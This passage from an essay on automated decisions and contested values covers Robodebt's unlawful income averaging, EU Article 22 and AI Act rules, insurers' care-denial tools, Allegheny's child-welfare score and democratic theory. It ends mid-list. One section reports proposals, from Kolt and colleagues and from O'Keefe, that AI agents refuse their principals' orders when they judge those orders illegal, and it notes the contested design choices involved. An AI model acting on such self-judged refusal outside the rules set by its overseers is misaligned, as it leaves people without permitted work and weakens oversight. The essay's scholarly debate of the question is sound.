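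Under the simplified rule, averaging produces a false debt even for someone who claims all year and reports every dollar. If she earns A$2,000 in half the fortnights and nothing in the rest, she is due no benefit in the fortnights she earns and A$600 in each of the others, or A$7,800 over the year. Averaging her income reduces this to A$200 in each of the 26 fortnights, or A$5,200. The A$2,600 difference arises because a benefit can't fall below zero, however much she earns in a fortnight.

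Choosing the period over which a welfare office measures income is a value judgment, and Australia's parliament had already made it. A department could reasonably argue for a year, since income tax works that way and a person who earned well until June may need less help in July. But to use a different period, it had to ask parliament to change the law, however accurate its tax data was.

The government set up a Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. The Commission found that averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces her preface, in which she writes that she had expected to learn how "such a patently unreliable methodology" became government policy, and was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public. One was that officials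 had taken little interest in whether it was legal. According to The New Daily, the inquiry heard that some had ignored advice on its legality.

Mortgage Business reports that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The New Daily reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. These figures can both be right, since not everyone who received a demand will have paid it. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, perhaps because it defines a victim more broadly.

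Australians could contest their debts, and many who did won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous tribunal decisions that struck down averaging while the scheme was running. But each decision settled one person's debt, and the department kept using the method against everyone else. It stopped raising debts solely by averaging in November 2019, about three years after heavy public criticism began. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful the same year, and in 2020 the government agreed to a settlement of A$1.2 billion. Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the Royal Commission, but no court could offer them a remedy.

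### Decisions that no human takes

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side of the story and contest the result. Welfare debts don't normally rest on a contract or consent, so a fully automated Robodebt in Europe would have needed a law to authorise it, which the Australian scheme lacked.

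An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by calculating a score and leaving the decision to another organisation. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a woman a credit score, and a bank then refused her a loan. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it (case C-634/21). The court rejected the argument that only the bank had made a decision. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to question, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty under Article 22 to help her.

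In 2025, the Court considered how much such a person may find out (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. An account of how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula would not. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator must see the information and weigh the company's interests against hers. Such an explanation would have shown the Australian shop assistant that the department had divided her yearly income by 26, so she would have known what to dispute.

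The word "solely" in Article 22 is still open to dispute. Amsterdam could have argued that the article didn't apply to Smart Check because employees were to review its flags. After the SCHUFA ruling, a judge would probably want to know how often those employees had disagreed with the model. The judge would also have to decide whether a needless investigation affects someone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

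The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes many AI systems used in hiring, credit and welfare as high-risk and regulates how organisations design and use them. Developers must build each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too readily, override its output and switch it off. An organisation that uses one must assign oversight to people with enough training and authority, though this does not guarantee that they will catch many mistakes. The Act also gives people who are seriously harmed by a decision based on the system's output a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

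Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes a May 2026 deal to postpone the EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for those used in areas such as hiring and welfare, and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The EU adopted this part of its reforms on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

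The AI Act might not cover Robodebt's averaging. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output, and its recitals (the explanatory passages that accompany an EU law) exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Dividing by 26 is such a rule. Article 22 of the GDPR covers any automated processing of personal data, however simple.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

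In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's data laws that would loosen Article 22. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, complained that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Both groups are campaigning against the change, but the Commission's wording supports their reading. A draft recital in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) describes solely automated decisions as "allowed when specific conditions are met". The change matters in doubtful cases because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, even though a ban with exceptions and a permission with conditions can cover the same cases on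 paper.

National governments were less keen on the new structure. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early text from the Council, where the governments negotiate, that appeared to drop it. In April 2026, the Council of the EU's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) confirmed that the compromise kept "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". The May draft (Council of the EU, 2026) again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to such decisions.

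Both drafts would nevertheless make the contract exception easier to use. If a bank approves loans by software alone and claims that this is necessary for the loan contract, a customer can now reply that a loan officer could have made the decision. Under the drafts, this reply would fail. The change has some merit, because a human could make almost any decision about a contract, so on the customer's reading the exception would almost never apply. But it's hard to see what the bank would then have to show to prove necessity. The Commission's recital would have firms choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions, so the bank would compare its software only with other software.

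The easier test also appears in a recital, not in the Article. As Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) explains, recitals can influence how courts interpret a law, but they aren't binding in the way its operative text is. Banks and customers may therefore have to wait for a judgment to learn what the new test means.

None of this is law yet. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the governments' ambassadors agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and that members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The two sides can start to negotiate only then, about 15 months after the Commission made its proposal.

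### Building the law into the tool

The rules described so far apply to the people and organisations that use a tool. Some researchers would also like AI systems themselves to follow the law. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey this work, which they call legal alignment, and divide it into three pathways:

1. An AI system can follow the content of the law, much as a person in its place would have to. It would not make fraudulent claims when it markets a product, and it would respect copyright when it builds a website, whether or not those laws formally apply to it.
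2. An AI system can borrow lawyers' methods of interpretation. A judge with an unusual case may compare it with earlier cases, or use accepted rules about which sources she may consult. Similar methods could help a model to apply the vague principles that its developer has written for it.
3. Designers can use legal concepts as a blueprint for making AI systems reliable and trustworthy. Law has long dealt with people who act on behalf of others, such as estate agents, and has developed ways to let them use their judgement without betraying their clients.

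The main argument for legal alignment is about authority. Companies mostly train their models on policies they wrote themselves, and Kolt and colleagues complain that the public has little say in these policies and often can't see how companies chose them. Laws in a democracy ideally come from open procedures that the community accepts. If someone asks a developer what gives a model the right to refuse a request, a statute is a better answer than a company document.

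In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues make the related proposal that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when the people they work for order them to. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that would loyally carry out illegal orders, including a government's. Kolt and colleagues add that lawmakers could go further and impose legal duties directly on AI systems. The law might then have to treat these systems as legal actors, as it treats companies, and concepts such as criminal intent may not suit AI systems.

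Robodebt shows why a tool that can block a decision might be worth having. Officials received advice that averaging was legally doubtful and some of them ignored it, but they could not have ignored software that blocked the debt calculations. This assumes the software would have applied the statute correctly. If the department had configured the software, it would probably have built in its own interpretation. If an outside body had configured it, that body would in effect have ruled on the scheme's legality before any court did, and someone would have to justify its authority to do so.

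Kolt and colleagues themselves list choices that a designer must make before a system can follow the law: which country's law applies, which areas of law to include, how to interpret them, how certain the system must be that it is complying, and how to enforce compliance. These choices are value inputs too. For example, a system that reads statutes literally might refuse to send an ambulance into a park that bans vehicles, while one that considers the purpose of the ban would send it. Lawyers have long disagreed about which approach is right, and Kolt and colleagues deliberately don't take sides.

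They claim only that legal alignment provides a "lower bound" that other approaches to safe and ethical AI can build on, and they don't want it to replace regulation of the companies. This limited claim seems right, because if Australia's parliament had legalised averaging in 2015, a tool that followed the law perfectly would have issued the same debts.

### Whether software could replace judges

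If software can follow the law, it may also be able to apply the law to others, as a judge does, which could help many people. Tasioulas cites OECD research finding that only 46 percent of the world's population lives under the protection of the law, and reports backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil.

He discusses several writers who think AI could do a judge's work. The law professor Eugene Volokh would, in principle, accept an AI judge if its written judgments persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as those of human judges, regardless of how it reached them. Richard Susskind, who writes about technology in the courts, thinks it is a fallacy to assume that machines can do human work only by copying how humans do it. Cass Sunstein, the defender of cost-benefit analysis, adds that algorithms remove "noise", or unwanted variation. Some judges are harsher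 than their colleagues, and the same judge may be harsher after his football team loses.

Robodebt shows that decisions can have very little noise and still be wrong. The department applied one formula to everybody, which kept noise low, but the formula repeatedly produced false debts. Sunstein could fairly answer that he distinguishes noise from bias, which is consistent error in one direction, and wants to reduce both. The example doesn't refute Volokh's proposal either, because a panel of lawyers would have rejected the debts.

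Tasioulas objects that these arguments pay too much attention to outputs and too little to the process. He distinguishes complying with a rule, which means being guided by it, from conforming to it, which means only producing the result it requires. A deep-learning system may conform to the law without complying with it, because nothing in its numerical weights need correspond to a legal rule.

Tasioulas begins his chapter with a passage from Plato about two kinds of doctor. One treats slaves, and prescribes without listening to them or explaining anything. The other treats free citizens, learns from them and their friends, and prescribes nothing until they agree. Tasioulas thinks people in court are owed something like the second doctor's treatment. They should get an explanation from someone who is answerable for the decision and stands in a reciprocal relationship with them. He concludes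 that accurate outputs aren't enough to justify replacing a judge with AI, but not that AI could never properly replace one.

Volokh could reply that a language model can write clear reasons, and may explain them more fully than a judge with a heavy caseload. But persuasive reasons aren't always the ones that produced the decision. If a lender refuses a woman credit because her file contains someone else's debt, she needs to know that the debt counted against her, and a well-written explanation of prudent lending won't tell her that. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure actually used, which supports Tasioulas here. Human judges sometimes rationalise too, so the difference is one of degree.

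His point about answerability is harder to dismiss. Holmes's inquiry heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours. It could investigate who had ignored legal advice because people had made those choices. An inquiry into an AI judge could question its developers, but they might truthfully say that none of them had decided the case.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that such worries justify a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he points out that human decision-makers can also be biased and hard to understand, and suggests that people might be better off with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Amsterdam's caseworkers support his argument, since a woman gains little from having a human decide her case if that person's bias leads to her being investigated.

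Huq's argument seems strongest for first decisions, where there are many similar cases and everyone agrees on the standard. Tasioulas's is strongest for appeals, where the complaint may be that the standard itself is unlawful. The Australian tribunals were valuable because their members could reject the whole method of averaging as well as check the arithmetic, whereas a machine calibrated to the department's past decisions would have approved the debts.

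### Gaps, delay and the cost of a lawyer

Even with good courts, many questions about tools would have no clear legal answer. Dr Goodwill would probably find no statute on whether to count lives or years, since legislators often leave such choices to professionals. Where there is a rule, it may be vague. In Europe, much depends on what counts as a "similarly significant" effect or a decision "necessary" for a contract. Vague words do allow judges to apply the law to tools the legislators never imagined. The Court of Justice could protect the woman in the SCHUFA case because "decision" was broad enough to include a score. But until a court rules, neither a bank nor its customers can be sure what the law requires, which is in tension with Fuller's principle that rules should be clear.

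Law is also slow. Robodebt ran for more than four years before it stopped, and the Royal Commission reported nearly four years after that. The AI Act's first duties on high-risk systems will begin more than three years after the Act became law, by which time companies will have replaced most of the models in use when legislators wrote it. Some delay is necessary to hear both sides and consult the public, but a tool can make thousands of decisions while a single appeal waits for a hearing.

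The people affected by a welfare tool's errors are often the least able to go to court. The government recovered about A$2,000 from the average Robodebt victim, which is a lot to someone on benefits but might not pay for many hours of a lawyer's time. Because the scheme reached back to 2010–11, some people would have needed payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. Free legal services helped, and the settlement spread the cost of suing over a large group. Without such help, most people will pay a debt they don't owe or give up, so a department can expect few appeals and keep running the scheme even if it loses all of them.

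## Professional ethics and the duty to use judgement

Many people never appeal against a wrong decision, so much depends on whoever handles their case first. If that person belongs to a profession, she has duties that her employer didn't set and can't remove.

Suppose a pharmacist receives a prescription for ten times the usual dose of a heart drug. A doctor has signed it, and the pharmacy's software accepts it. Other pharmacists would still expect her to telephone the doctor, and to withhold the drug if the answer doesn't satisfy her. Her position has the four parts that make up a profession's ethics:

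- A role with a defined client. She serves the patient at the counter. Some other professions serve the public as a whole.
- Duties of loyalty and competence. She may not recommend a drug because it earns the shop more, and she must know which doses are dangerous.
- Discretion in the single case. She may depart from the routine when the case in front of her calls for it.
- Discipline by peers. Other pharmacists help to decide whether she keeps her licence.

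Lawyers call someone who owes this kind of loyalty a fiduciary. As *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) explains, a fiduciary has expertise that the client lacks and could use it to take advantage of her. A patient can't easily tell whether she needs an operation or the surgeon just profits from it, so the law requires the surgeon to act in her interest.

Professional ethics differs from personal conscience, which binds only the person who has it. If a pharmacist privately believes that people take too many painkillers, no board will discipline a colleague who disagrees. Professional ethics also differs from company policy. A pharmacy chain can tell the pharmacist to fill every valid prescription within five minutes, and can drop the rule next week. She can reply that she might lose her licence if she follows it in this case. A profession's code can also conflict with the law, as when medical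 associations tell doctors not to take part in lawful executions.

### What a score leaves to judgement

A tool can use only facts recorded in a form it can read. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a risk score helps staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes a worker who handled a report with a score of 20, the highest possible. The family had a long record with public services, but the child was already in custody, so the worker saw no use in investigating. In another case, the tool gave a low score to a report that a mother was withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The worker wanted to investigate because the allegation was serious and similar to an earlier one. Designers could add some of these facts to the data, but they would struggle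 to anticipate everything that might matter.

A score also describes a group, while a professional has a duty of care to the individual. Suppose half the patients with a certain fracture need 10 days of rehabilitation and half need 30. A tool that predicts 20 days for every patient is exactly right on average, but an insurer that stopped paying after 20 days would pay for ten unneeded days for half the patients and send the others home ten days early. A doctor who examines a patient can often tell which half he belongs to. Better predictions would reduce this problem, but the doctor's duty to put the patient first when the patient and the insurer want different things comes from her profession's ethics, not from the predictions.

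Someone must also answer for the decision. A patient, a court or a medical board can ask a doctor why she sent someone home early, and a bad answer can end her career. Expecting to have to answer may improve decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research in which accountability reduced automation bias, the tendency to follow a tool despite signs that it is wrong.

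### Health insurers and the doctor's signature

In health insurance, the clinician who reviews a case often works for the organisation that pays for the care. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need.

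According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, the complaint alleges that about 90 percent of appeals against these denials succeeded but only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. The 90 percent covers only denials that were appealed, so people online are wrong to treat it as the tool's error rate. For every 100,000 denials, the alleged figures imply 200 appeals and 180 successes. They don't show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong, and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Private Medicare plans as a group showed a similar pattern in 2023. They lost more than 80 percent of appeals against refusals to authorise care, and patients appealed against only about 12 percent of those refusals.

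The newsletter also reports that internal documents from naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the tool, set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the predicted number of days. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average of a worker's cases, she could give one patient an extra week only by shortening other patients' stays by a week in total. Either way, staff had reason to fear departing from the score, whereas a medical board would be more concerned about a doctor who followed a score she knew to be wrong.

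UnitedHealth has denied that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need. The company is still fighting the case. Humana faces a similar suit over the same tool, and Cigna is defending one over a different system, which allegedly let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second.

California's SB 1120 reserves decisions about medical necessity for clinicians, which gives patients a person to hold responsible. That accountability is valuable, but it protects patients only if the clinician has the time and freedom to disagree with the software. A doctor who denied one claim a second would not have time to judge whether the care was necessary.

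Medicare, the US public insurance program for people over 65 or with disabilities, is testing how far clinicians can control such tools. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR in six states. Doctors treating patients in the traditional, government-run plan must either seek approval for about a dozen kinds of treatment, including steroid injections into the spine, or have their claims reviewed before Medicare pays. Six private companies use AI to help review the requests. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports that only licensed clinicians may recommend refusing payment.

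Medicare pays these companies a share of the money it saves on denied treatment. It has also said it will penalise them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026). A clinician who works for one of them has a licence and some discretion, but her employer earns more when she denies treatment. The penalties weaken that incentive only when someone notices a wrongful denial, which may be rare if few patients appeal.

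Medicare's officials can reply that the treating doctor has a conflict of interest too. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, so doctors earn more by providing more services. Average spending on each use of skin substitutes, which cover wounds, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to figures from the health research organisation KFF cited by Financial Express. In CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, Mehmet Oz, who runs the agency in charge of Medicare, says the aim is to provide needed care, "not the care some unscrupulous doctor wants to use on you." The doctor's conflict of interest is a good reason to have someone check requests, but a weaker reason to pay that person a share of the value of the care they refuse.

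The pilot has reduced treatment. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch (summarised in HealthDay, *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program*, 2026). Over the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent relative to the earlier level, and the other services by 19.5 percent. Neprash said they couldn't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The figures could be the same whether the tool blocked only useless injections or blocked injections at random.

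Requiring approval also burdens patients who do get their treatment. Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, drives two and a half hours to a clinic for his injections, CBS News reports. On one trip this year he learned that he needed approval first, so he had to return about a month later and spent ten hours on the road for one injection. In Texas, officials and Cohere Health, the company involved, estimated that only 62 percent of requests succeeded at the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Cohere Health says its technology is "never used to deny care", which could be true if its clinicians make every refusal. Critics in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* doubt that busy clinicians will overrule the AI often enough for their review to protect patients.

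In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted to block federal funding for the WISeR prior authorization pilot, according to The National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026). The committee's vote could not end the pilot by itself, and it was still running in the autumn.

### The Allegheny call screeners

Allegheny County's child-welfare score provides better evidence of what workers do when they can overrule a tool. Since August 2016, staff on the county's hotline have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports to investigate. Its first version drew on county records such as earlier child-welfare cases, criminal history and use of public services. One model predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and another whether somebody would report the child again if it didn't.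 Staff saw a single score from 1 to 20, which was the higher of the two results for the family's highest-scoring child. If the foster-care score was 18 or more, the software called for an investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

For more than a year, a software fault made the tool calculate some inputs wrongly, so some of the scores it showed were too high or too low. This let De-Arteaga and colleagues test whether staff simply followed the displayed score. They worked out what the scores should have been and examined staff decisions on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those where the correct score was higher, and about 30 percent of the rest. The correct score would have made no difference if staff had simply followed the displayed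 one.

The workers also resisted some false alarms. They investigated 66 percent of all reports that the software marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57 percent of those marked by mistake. After the tool was introduced, they investigated more of the reports with very high correct scores and fewer of those with low ones, so they weren't ignoring it.

These results are encouraging, but more than half of the families marked by mistake were still investigated. Below the highest scores, workers were much better at spotting risk that the tool had missed than risk it had exaggerated. They could also look up the original records and had learned the job before the tool existed, advantages that staff elsewhere may lack. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work with the score already on the screen will do as well. Research cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023)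 found that staff received minimal information about how the tool worked and made a game of learning to predict it, which is a poor basis for meeting a duty of competence.

Cheng and colleagues asked how workers' discretion affected racial disparities. They compared what workers had done with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. The county later sent them better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the analysis:

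| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points | Gap in the first analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 11.3 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 9 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 20 |

Following the tool alone would have led to investigations of about 59 percent of these children, compared with 47 percent when workers used it. Investigating more children can by itself widen the gap between black and white children, but the ratio between their investigation rates would also have been higher under the tool alone. Black children would have been 1.36 times as likely as white children to be investigated under the tool alone, compared with 1.16 times as likely when workers used it.

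The researchers also observed and interviewed 13 workers to find out why. Many thought the tool gave too much weight to contact with public services. Private therapy doesn't appear in the county's records, so a poorer family that uses public services for the same problems has a longer record than a family that pays for a therapist. Black families in Allegheny also have more contact with public services. Some workers consciously allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. Others just considered the whole case, and one supervisor said the smaller gap was "not the intention, just the outcome."

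The new data reversed another finding. In the first analysis, the tool alone predicted outcomes more accurately than workers did (51.0 percent versus 46.5 percent). In the second, it was slightly less accurate than workers (48.4 percent versus 50.4 percent). Stapleton and colleagues now think they can't tell from these data which is more accurate. They add that the comparison may be unfair to workers, who weren't trying to predict the outcomes the tool was built to predict.

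### Bias and self-protection among professionals

The most recent Allegheny study reflects less well on professionals. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) compared decisions before and after the tool's introduction, using reports from 2010 to 2020. They estimate that before the tool, screeners were 8.8 to 10.5 percentage points more likely to investigate a black child than a white child with the same potential for future maltreatment. The tool reduced the overall gap in investigations, which had been 11 points, by 3.3 points, and the gap in removals from home by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. Differences between individual screeners also shrank, which suggests that what happened to a family had partly depended on which screener took the call.

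They call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical", because the tool was not designed to work without people. Two of the three authors helped to develop the tool, which is a reason to want an independent replication, but their findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. Workers with the tool may be fairer than either alone, and a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills in another county, *Better Together?* (2025), also found benefits from combining the two.

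The county still presents the tool as a success. Allegheny County DHS's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* credits the tool with cutting the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk reports from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Logan Stapleton had earlier told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Pulitzer Center, that the county's claims about accuracy and disparity were misleading. A federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination by the tool has been open since 2022 without public findings, according to *The Number That Knocks* (2026), a report by Project Milk Carton, an activist group that opposes such tools.

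Discretion can also let professionals avoid ever changing their minds. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm relied too much on the past and didn't account for the context, and they rarely changed their decisions to match it. Allegheny's workers gave similar reasons for overrides that seem to have reduced unfairness. A worker's explanation therefore isn't enough to establish that an override was wise, and somebody also has to check what happened to the children afterwards.

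Professions also have an interest in protecting themselves. Doctors who judge another doctor may sympathise with him, and outsiders often lack the knowledge to challenge their decision. The history of medicine gives some grounds for suspicion. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) notes that the American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, was paternalistic, and that respect for patients' own choices became more important only later. Some reforms came from outside the profession. The US Congress, for example, passed the National Research Act of 1974 in response to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left black men with syphilis untreated.

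The objection is a strong argument against letting professionals supervise themselves. It is a weaker argument for removing their discretion, because a naviHealth employee with no discretion would have had to end coverage for a patient she knew was unfit to go home. Allegheny's rule for the highest scores is a reasonable compromise. Staff can refuse to investigate only if a supervisor agrees and records the reasons, so an outsider can later look for patterns in the refusals.

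Loyalty doesn't settle every question, even for an unbiased and conscientious professional. Dr Goodwill owed Webster and Suarez the same loyalty but had only one bed. An insurer's reviewer who approved every request would be loyal to each patient, but everyone's premiums would rise. Medical ethics can require the reviewer to consider each patient carefully and ignore her employer's profits, but it doesn't determine how much a society should spend on rehabilitation.

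### Whether AI developers belong to a profession

The ethics of doctors and social workers applies to people who use a tool, while the people who build it make many of the value judgements. By 2019 at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that the resemblance was misleading, because medicine has four things that make its principles effective and AI development lacks them:

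1. Medicine has a common aim, the patient's health, and doctors have fiduciary duties to patients. AI developers mostly work for companies whose main duties are to shareholders.
2. Medicine has a long history from which doctors have learned what good practice involves. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable tradition.
3. Medicine has ways of turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees, precedents and detailed codes. Developers have design methods that consider values, but researchers have tested these mainly in universities.
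4. Medicine can punish. A doctor may lose her licence, whereas a programmer whose professional association expels him can carry on programming.

Amsterdam's experience supports the third point. Its data scientists accepted that their welfare model should be fair, but that principle didn't determine which measure of fairness to use. Mittelstadt warns that agreement on words such as "fairness" hides real disagreement, which emerges only when someone has to build something.

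In the best-known test of a code for programmers, published in 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill examined whether the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest computing societies, changed the decisions of software engineers and students. Mittelstadt reports that the code had little effect. This doesn't show that programmers are unusually indifferent to ethics, since reading a page of the Hippocratic Oath might not change how doctors behave either. Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis of codes in general, which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes helped when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

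His first contrast is probably the weakest. A civil engineer has no patient either, but she owes a duty to everyone who will cross her bridge, and many countries license engineers. An AI developer could owe a similar duty to the public. Mittelstadt himself suggests licensing developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with those who build facial recognition for the police. The bigger obstacle is that large teams build these systems, often without any one person understanding the whole, so a licensing board would struggle to decide whose licence to take away. He also worries that a focus on individual ethics lets companies avoid responsibility. In the nH Predict case, managers set the 1 percent target, and a more ethical programmer might not have been able to prevent it.

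Since 2019, lawmakers have partly addressed the fourth gap, but mostly by regulating organisations, as the EU's AI Act does, or by relying on existing professions, as SB 1120 and WISeR do. These measures don't give a developer a licence, a client or a board of peers. A programmer who thinks a tool is unsafe can usually rely only on her conscience and her contract, whereas a pharmacist can tell her manager that following an instruction would end her career.

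*Who Does Your AI Work For?* instead proposes designing AI assistants as fiduciaries, loyal to the people who use them. This would supply the defined client that Mittelstadt found missing, and an assistant that recommended a worse product because its maker earned a commission would clearly breach that duty. But an assistant cannot lose a career, so the penalty would have to fall on the company. The proposal would also do little for someone like Gene Lokken, because the user of nH Predict was his insurer.

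## Democratic authority over contested values

A medical board can take away the licence of a doctor who neglects her patients, but it has no authority to decide how much a country spends on rehabilitation. That decision affects patients, taxpayers and people who pay insurance premiums, and in a democracy they all have an equal say in it, directly or through representatives. The losers have to live with the result, but it isn't obvious why they should accept it. A woman who thinks the health budget is disgracefully low has no reason to change her mind just because 53 percent of voters disagree with her.

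### Deciding together while disagreeing

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from two facts about modern societies, which he calls the "circumstances of politics". Latham-Gambi (2020), in *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics*, sets them out:

- People feel the need for a common framework, decision or course of action.
- They disagree about what it should be.

Politics requires both disagreement and the need for a common decision. Two friends who disagree about whether Bach was better than Mozart don't have to settle the question, but a town that disagrees about fluoride does, because its water either contains it or doesn't. Latham-Gambi also distinguishes disagreement from mere conflict. Two people who both intend to take the last biscuit are in conflict, but they disagree only if each thinks she ought to have it.

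Waldron models the idea on David Hume and John Rawls's view that questions of justice arise only in certain conditions, such as moderate scarcity, since nobody would need a fair way to share unlimited resources. Waldron thinks political philosophers similarly can't assume that neighbors agree about justice. When people choose a way of making decisions, he wants them to set aside their own views about what the right decisions would be.

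The political theorist Charles Beitz thought this made equality too narrow, because a majority can count everyone's vote fairly and still treat a minority with contempt. Waldron accepts that respect for people has something to do with results, but he replies that a society can't use good results as its test for choosing a procedure, because its members disagree about which results are good. If a hospital gives the choice of a triage rule to whichever committee is most likely to choose correctly, the doctors who want to save the most lives will propose one committee and those who want to save the most years of life will propose another, so the hospital will still face the same disagreement.

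Waldron favors majority voting. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, quotes his view that it is "a respectful procedure" because it gives each person's view equal weight in choosing the group's view. David Estlund pointed out that a coin toss also treats everyone equally. Latham-Gambi answers that a random choice may be fair but isn't something people do together. On his reading, the need to act together is the more basic of Waldron's two facts, and citizens should be able to see a decision as their own community's even when they voted against it.

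Estlund raises a different problem for Waldron, who thinks that political authority must be justifiable to each person subject to it. If that means nobody may have a reasonable objection, then no government has authority over anyone, because reasonable people disagree about nearly everything in politics and somebody will reasonably object even to majority rule. Estlund suggests that Waldron could avoid this conclusion by allowing that a claim to authority can be justifiable to a person who still reasonably objects to it. This is sensible for elections, since a voter may think her country's voting system is bad and still recognise that it gave her as much weight as anybody else. But Waldron would then need to explain what makes a decision justifiable to someone who rejects it.

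### Christiano's argument from public equality

Thomas Christiano's theory offers such an explanation. Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, summarises it, and its main steps are roughly these:

1. Justice requires a society to advance its members' interests equally.
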